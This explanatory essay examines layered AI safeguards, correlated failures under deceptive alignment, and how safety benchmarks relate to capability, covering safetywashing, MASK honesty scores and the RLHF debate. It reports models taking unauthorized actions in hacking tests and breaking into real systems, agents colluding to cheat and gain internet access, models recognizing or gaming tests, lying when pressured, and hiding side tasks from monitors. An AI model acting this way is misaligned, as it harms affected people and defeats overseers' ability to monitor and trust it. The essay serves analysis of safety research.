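The dispute is partly about how completely deception would defeat each layer. In the earlier calculation, the shared condition defeated all three layers with certainty, and the total risk was about 5%. If that condition instead raised each layer's failure rate to only 50%, and the layers were otherwise independent, the chance of all three failing would be about 0.7%. Layering helps against a deceptive system that sometimes makes mistakes, but hardly at all against one that can reliably beat every layer. Its value therefore depends heavily on how capable the system is compared with its safeguards.

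### The evidence from 2026

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes a layered argument of this kind. The company says that its models probably have no strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment across all situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe anyway. But it is less confident in the safeguards in the case that worries Yudkowsky and Soares, where misalignment is pervasive and undetected. It considers a catastrophe only "somewhat likely" to be mitigated in that case, compared with "likely" if a model is misaligned only in certain contexts.

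METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk as of July was probably low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. After reading material withheld from the public, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They worked only from the company's internal version of the report and did not test the safeguards themselves.

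The review found that the most important protection was the models' lack of ability, a protection that is likely to weaken as models improve. It does not show that the layers would fail together. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published two weeks later, again judged the risk of catastrophe low but found it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating research. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these abilities are getting harder to measure.

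Tests are another possible shared point of failure. Developers use them to estimate how well many safeguards work, so a model that recognizes tests could make several layers look better than they are. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) recounts that the UK AI Security Institute found Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions in 9 of 43 runs of a hacking exercise. These actions affected real people and organizations. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether the reason was better training or awareness of being tested.

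More testing of the same kind may not settle the matter. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether companies' training has simply taught models to game alignment benchmarks. Anthropic acknowledges in its risk report that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes. The ability to recognize tests would greatly help a deceptively aligned model, though models that aren't deceptively aligned can have it too.

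Layers could also lose their independence if AIs influence one another. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, write that groups of agents at OpenAI coordinated over the summer of 2026 to cheat on tasks and gain internet access, and that the agents also pressured one another and chose leaders.

If so, an agent's failure rate when it works alone may not predict its failure rate in a group well, which would matter for any plan in which AIs check one another. The account supports the worry that AIs will collude. But people discovered the agents' activity, so the account is weaker evidence that AIs can already hide plans to collude from everyone.

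### When the shared failure is the organization

Specialists in system safety, who study how whole organizations and technologies produce accidents, criticize the Swiss cheese model for a different reason, which is that it treats failures as random (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026). *Unsafe at any AUC* also warns against multiplying the failure rates of separate parts, because a very small result gives people a false sense of control. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, for example, some people at NASA and its contractors knew that its rubber seals could fail, but the organization did not bring that knowledge together and act on it.

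Several AI accidents in 2026 fit this description. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the company's models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The models were running without their usual safeguards, a configuration error had connected the test environment to the internet, and Anthropic's first review missed one of the cases. These failures were not independent, because the models lacked safeguards and believed they were in a simulation as a result of being tested. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed both poor operational security and the models' willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

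Hendrycks accepts much of the system-safety criticism. He and his coauthors called their 2021 figure "highly simplified", and his textbook reports that safety engineers largely consider such models "overly simplistic and outdated". The textbook explains that accidents can happen even when every part works as designed. NASA's Mars Polar Lander crashed in 1999 because its sensors registered the unfolding of its legs as a landing, and the software shut off the engines too early. Feedback loops also cause problems, as a system that ranks advertisements by clicks may keep a poor one at the top because that position attracts more clicks.

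Kroll and colleagues cite the 2021 paper as an example of the mistaken belief that AI is too new for traditional ideas about safety. The criticism is only partly fair. Hendrycks and colleagues doubted that older methods of software safety would carry over, but they also recommended running AI systems with the caution used in nuclear power plants and on aircraft carriers. A year later, Hendrycks and Mazeika argued that safety depends on the whole system of people and technology, including safety culture and competitive pressure.

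Competitive pressure can weaken every layer at once. A company racing a rival may shorten its red teaming, spend less on monitoring and release a model early, and another layer does not help if the company neglects it too. Extra layers can also cause problems. According to normal accident theory, which the textbook discusses, accidents are inevitable in very complex systems where trouble spreads quickly from one part to another. Additional safety features make such systems more complex, and several monitors may give operators contradictory instructions.

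The textbook counters this pessimism with organizations, such as air traffic control, that run dangerous technology with few accidents. They study near misses, and any employee can raise an alarm. But their operators understand the technology almost completely, and their procedures have changed little in decades. AI developers can copy these organizations' habits, but they understand their models poorly and replace them every few months.

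## Can safety be improved separately from capability?

Layers of protection help only if they improve at least as fast as the danger grows. This is hard to judge in AI because a more capable model often scores better on safety tests but can also do more harm. Hendrycks and Mazeika therefore ask safety researchers to show that their methods do more than make models more capable.

### Models A, B and C

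General capabilities are a model's overall competence at typical tasks, such as reasoning, prediction and planning. Improving them can make a model safer, because a model that predicts the effects of its actions well will cause fewer accidents, and one that plans further ahead may avoid steps it cannot undo. But the same skills can help a model deceive people, or help someone who wants to use it as a weapon. Hendrycks and Mazeika draw on the old distinction between intellectual and moral virtues, by which a quick-witted and rigorous person is not necessarily honest or kind.

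Suppose two methods each improve model A's score on a safety test. The first produces model B, which is no more capable than A in general. The second produces model C, which is also more capable at everything else. Model C's added capability is a capabilities externality, a gain in general capabilities that is a side effect of safety research. Model B is clearly an improvement. Model C is safer than A only if its greater ability to avoid mistakes outweighs its greater ability to do damage, and the safety test measures only the ability to avoid mistakes.

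Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that safety research should at least improve the balance between safety and capabilities, which means raising safety by more than growing capability would have raised it anyway. They add that more cautious researchers should avoid advancing capabilities even as a side effect. Hendrycks and Mazeika don't consider capability bad in itself, but plenty of other people are already working on it.

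### Measuring the difference

They propose a test in which researchers measure how much their method improves a safety metric and how much it changes a measure of general capabilities, such as accuracy at recognizing images. Researchers can claim progress only if safety improved by more than the change in capability would explain.

Hendrycks and Mazeika apply this to anomaly detection. They plot image classifiers' performance at detecting anomalies against their accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs. For ordinary classifiers, the two rise together. A method that improves detection only by making the classifier more accurate moves it along this trend and leaves it no safer than it would have been by default. But detection can also improve with little change in accuracy, which moves the classifier above the trend.

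If a method adds ΔS points of detection and ΔC points of accuracy, and the trend has slope b, its progress on safety is ΔS − bΔC. For example, if each point of accuracy usually brings half a point of detection, a method that adds 4 points of accuracy and 2 of detection makes no progress on safety (2 − 0.5 × 4 = 0). A method that adds 3 points of detection and no accuracy makes 3 points of progress.

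The result is only as good as the measure of capability. A method might leave ImageNet accuracy unchanged and still make a product easier to sell, and the revenue could pay for stronger models. Hendrycks and Mazeika try to cover such indirect effects with an x-risk sheet, a 15-question form that researchers fill in about their own work. They answer, for example, how the work "hastens general capabilities or the onset of x-risks". The completed sheet for a set of 25 text adventure games, which test whether AI agents behave morally, includes an admission that the developers sped up a popular software library to run their experiments.

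Another question is whether the approach trades off against capability or economic value. The answer on the sheet for adversarial training, which trains a classifier on images altered to fool it, is yes, because the method lowers accuracy on ordinary images and makes training much more expensive. Adversarial training therefore satisfies the rule against externalities, but most image classifiers in use are trained without it. This is awkward for the stricter standard, because companies are least likely to adopt methods that bring no commercial benefit unless regulators require them.

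### How many safety tests measure capability

Two years later, CAIS researchers applied the idea to AI safety benchmarks. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general capability. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores that differed most between models. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, so they used it as an overall capabilities score.

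Next they compared the models' ranking on capability with their ranking on each safety benchmark. The correlation is 100% if the two rankings are the same, −100% if one is the reverse of the other, and near zero if they are unrelated. They also compared the safety rankings with the amount of computation used to train each model, where they could estimate it. In the selection below, a higher benchmark score always means a safer model.

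| Property | Benchmark | Correlation with capability | Correlation with computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding long texts, for research on supervising AI | QuALITY | 88.8% | 91.6% |
| Recognizing moral considerations | ETHICS | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% | 83.1% |
| Giving answers people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| Resisting computer-generated attacks on safeguards | GCG | −28.4% | −9.2% |
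| Behaving ethically in text games | MACHIAVELLI | −49.9% | −31.6% |
| Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | Sycophancy | −66.8% | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% | −91.1% |

The capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so the first four benchmarks behaved much like capability tests. Ren and colleagues found the same for around half of the benchmarks they studied. They call presenting a capability gain as a safety advance "safetywashing", and they recommend reporting the capabilities correlation of every new safety benchmark.

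Whether calibration appears separate from capability can depend on the metric. One measure of calibration, the Brier score, is the average squared gap between a model's stated confidence and the actual outcome, so lower scores are better. A model that is always 70% confident and right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. A model that is always 95% confident and right 95% of the time is equally well calibrated but scores about 0.05. The Brier score therefore also depends on accuracy, and its correlation with accuracy was 95.5% for language models. A metric that isolates calibration error had a correlation of only 20.1%.

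Safety work on a property can be useful even when scores for that property correlate highly with capability. If a new training method made every model 10 points more truthful, their ranking would stay the same, and so would the correlation. The finding is that a company cannot offer a high score on such a benchmark as evidence of safety work. Some of the negative correlations are also less informative than they look. The one for biological weapons was almost inevitable, because models score as safer on that benchmark when they know less about dangerous biology, and more capable models know more biology.

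The models in that study are now long out of date, and the correlations can change. ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that are hard for image classifiers, may once have measured a distinct kind of robustness, but by 2024 its correlation with ordinary accuracy was 97.9%. More recent comparisons still show safety varying separately from capability in some areas. According to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, leading models differ little in their knowledge relevant to chemical weapons but greatly in how often they refuse harmful requests about chemistry. Thirty percent of the models refused more than 80% of these requests, while 25% refused fewer than 40%. CAIS now ranks models on risk separately from their abilities, in a dashboard described in its *AI Safety Newsletter #66*.

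### Honesty and accuracy

A model can do well on TruthfulQA just by knowing more. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) aims to measure honesty separately. It defines a model's belief as the answer the model gives consistently when nothing pushes it to answer otherwise. The model lies when it makes a statement that contradicts this belief in order to get someone to accept that statement. Accuracy depends instead on whether the belief is true.

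One of their propositions is that the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%). The researchers ask the model about this neutrally three times, then ask two related questions to check its consistency. Separately, they give it a task in which the truth is inconvenient, such as writing a press statement. A second model extracts the claim from each answer so that a program can compare the claims. On a sample of 150 cases, this procedure agreed with human labels 86.4% of the time.

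The benchmark has 1,500 such examples. Among ten prominent models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least often, on 26.6% of examples, and Grok 2 lied most often, on 63%. Across 27 models, training computation had a correlation of 87.3% with accuracy and −59.9% with honesty. The negative correlation with honesty may be exaggerated, because MASK does not count a statement as a lie if the model has no consistent belief, and small models more often have none.

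The researchers also tried two remedies on two small Llama 2 models. Adding an instruction to be honest raised the models' honesty scores by 12.2% and 8.8%. Using representation engineering for honesty raised them by 6.6% and 13.1%. Both remedies improved honesty without a larger model but didn't come close to eliminating lies.

A reader commenting on the Center for AI Safety's *AISN 49 Superintelligence Strategy*, a newsletter that reported the results, objected to calling this dishonesty, since more capable models may just be better at playing whatever role a prompt implies. Ren and colleagues had asked GPT-4o afterward, outside the role, whether its statements were true, and its answers matched their labels in 83.6% of cases. That is good evidence that the model could tell its statement from its belief, but an actor can do that too. Whether the model was being dishonest or playing a role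 hardly matters to someone misled by the press statement, but it matters a great deal for predicting deceptive alignment, because a model that lies on request may not lie unasked.

Some developers have since raised their scores considerably. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's tests, gives MASK honesty rates of 89.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 95.4% for the more capable Claude Mythos Preview. Scale Labs' *MASK*, a leaderboard based on 500 unpublished examples, lists scores from about 42% to 96%. These scores include evasive answers and cases without a clear belief, which make up roughly 25% to 35% of the total, so a score of 95% does not mean a model told the truth 95% of the time.

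The leaderboard also suggests that a developer's choices matter more than capability alone. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.3% normally and 82.1% when it reasoned at length before answering. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 49.7% at its lowest reasoning setting and 46.8% at its highest, a difference within the margin of error.

Honesty can also fall as capability rises. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, describes the model as the company's most capable but less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It more often complies when a developer instructs it to make a false claim that it judges to do little harm. It improved on other measures of honesty, and is less likely than earlier models, for example, to invent a file's contents or report an unfinished task as finished.

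Broader measures of alignment are only loosely related to capability. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was less aligned than the company's more capable recent models. But Mythos 5.1 behaved slightly worse overall than Claude Opus 5, even though it seems to be more capable. Mythos 5.1 outperforms Fable 5 on most tests of ability, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 describes Opus 5 as no more capable overall than Fable 5.

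### The dispute over human feedback

The hardest case for Hendrycks and Mazeika's rule is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), or training on people's ratings. Safety researchers helped develop it, and companies came to use it to help make chatbots useful. Hendrycks and Mazeika warn that people prefer smarter answers, so training on their preferences can amount to making a model more capable. They would rather researchers model lasting human values, such as friendship and knowledge.

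In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) defends RLHF, which he worked on at OpenAI. He argues that researchers need to implement basic solutions before they can work productively on harder problems, and that more ambitious methods such as debate use the same techniques. RLHF also lets them produce realistic examples of models that mislead their overseers. He thinks it had little effect on the pace of AI, since imitating good answers works nearly as well and companies would have adopted RLHF eventually. He guesses that his own work brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

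A critic in the comments replied that RLHF was the main reason for ChatGPT's success, and that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as about $10 billion of investment. Christiano answered that $10 billion was only 2% to 5% of the critic's own estimate of total AI investment, and estimated that never releasing ChatGPT would have delayed AI progress by one to four weeks. The critic thought the $10 billion would speed up AI three to five times as much as ordinary AI investment. The critic also cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, as an example of how badly a product could turn out without RLHF, though this relied on a guess about how Microsoft had trained it.

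Christiano's case is stronger on RLHF's benefits than on its harms. Later safety research, including several of the alignment techniques that Dung and Mai compared, did build on RLHF. If others would have developed it anyway, as he claims, he did less harm but also contributed less to safety. The two-step test could not have settled the argument, because most of the alleged harm came through products, investment and competition, which capability benchmarks don't measure.

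### Three other objections

Some safety problems may appear only in more capable models, which could be a reason for safety researchers to build such models. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that existing models already offer enough important problems to study, and that researchers can wait for others to build stronger ones. This is a good reason for safety researchers not to build the models themselves, but if they wait, they will begin to study some dangers only after someone has created them. That would be too late if Yudkowsky is right that alignment has to work on the first critical try.

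A second objection is that developers with good motives should build powerful AI before careless ones do. Hendrycks and Mazeika doubt that anyone can reliably keep a large lead, and add that even if someone could, spending more on safety might reduce risk further. This is a strong reply to a company that wants to win the race, but a weaker one to a company that wants only to stay near the front, where it can study the newest models and influence its rivals, because that doesn't require a large lead.

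Critics also feared that safety work would create false confidence and lead companies to release models too early. In 2022, Hendrycks and Mazeika answered that many companies had no credible safety effort, and treated false confidence mainly as a future problem to guard against. Their reply is less convincing now, because *Safetywashing*, a 2024 paper that Hendrycks coauthored, describes companies using safety benchmarks for public relations.

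### Separate from capability, but from one another?

The benchmark results support part of Hendrycks's position. Refusals and honesty under pressure vary widely among models of similar ability, and developers can improve them with targeted training. Researchers can therefore make progress on such problems without first solving alignment as a whole. When a property improves with scale, Ren and colleagues advise leaving it to ordinary progress and working on flaws that will persist in later models. By that standard, some safety problems need little special effort, even if they are important.

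But a safety problem that is separate from capability may not be separate from other safety problems. Scores for honesty and resistance to attack could both be uncorrelated with capability but correlated with each other, for instance because both depend on whether a model recognizes that it is being tested. To find out, researchers would have to compare safety properties with one another among equally capable models. *Safetywashing* correlates each property only with capability and computation.

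The results also fit part of the central-problem view. Ren and colleagues call alignment theory "a counterproductive paradigm" for guiding research, but in their data moral knowledge improved with capability while sycophancy got worse. Soares would expect something like this, although tests on current models cannot settle his prediction of a sharp left turn. The high MASK scores of some capable models are weak evidence against it, and the decline in Mythos 5.1 is weak evidence for it.

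Greater capability can also weaken a layer of defense that hasn't changed. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models it had tested at controlling the content of its written reasoning and at completing hidden side tasks without detection. The company takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. A monitor that worked on an earlier model therefore needs to be retested on each successor, even if the monitor stays the same.
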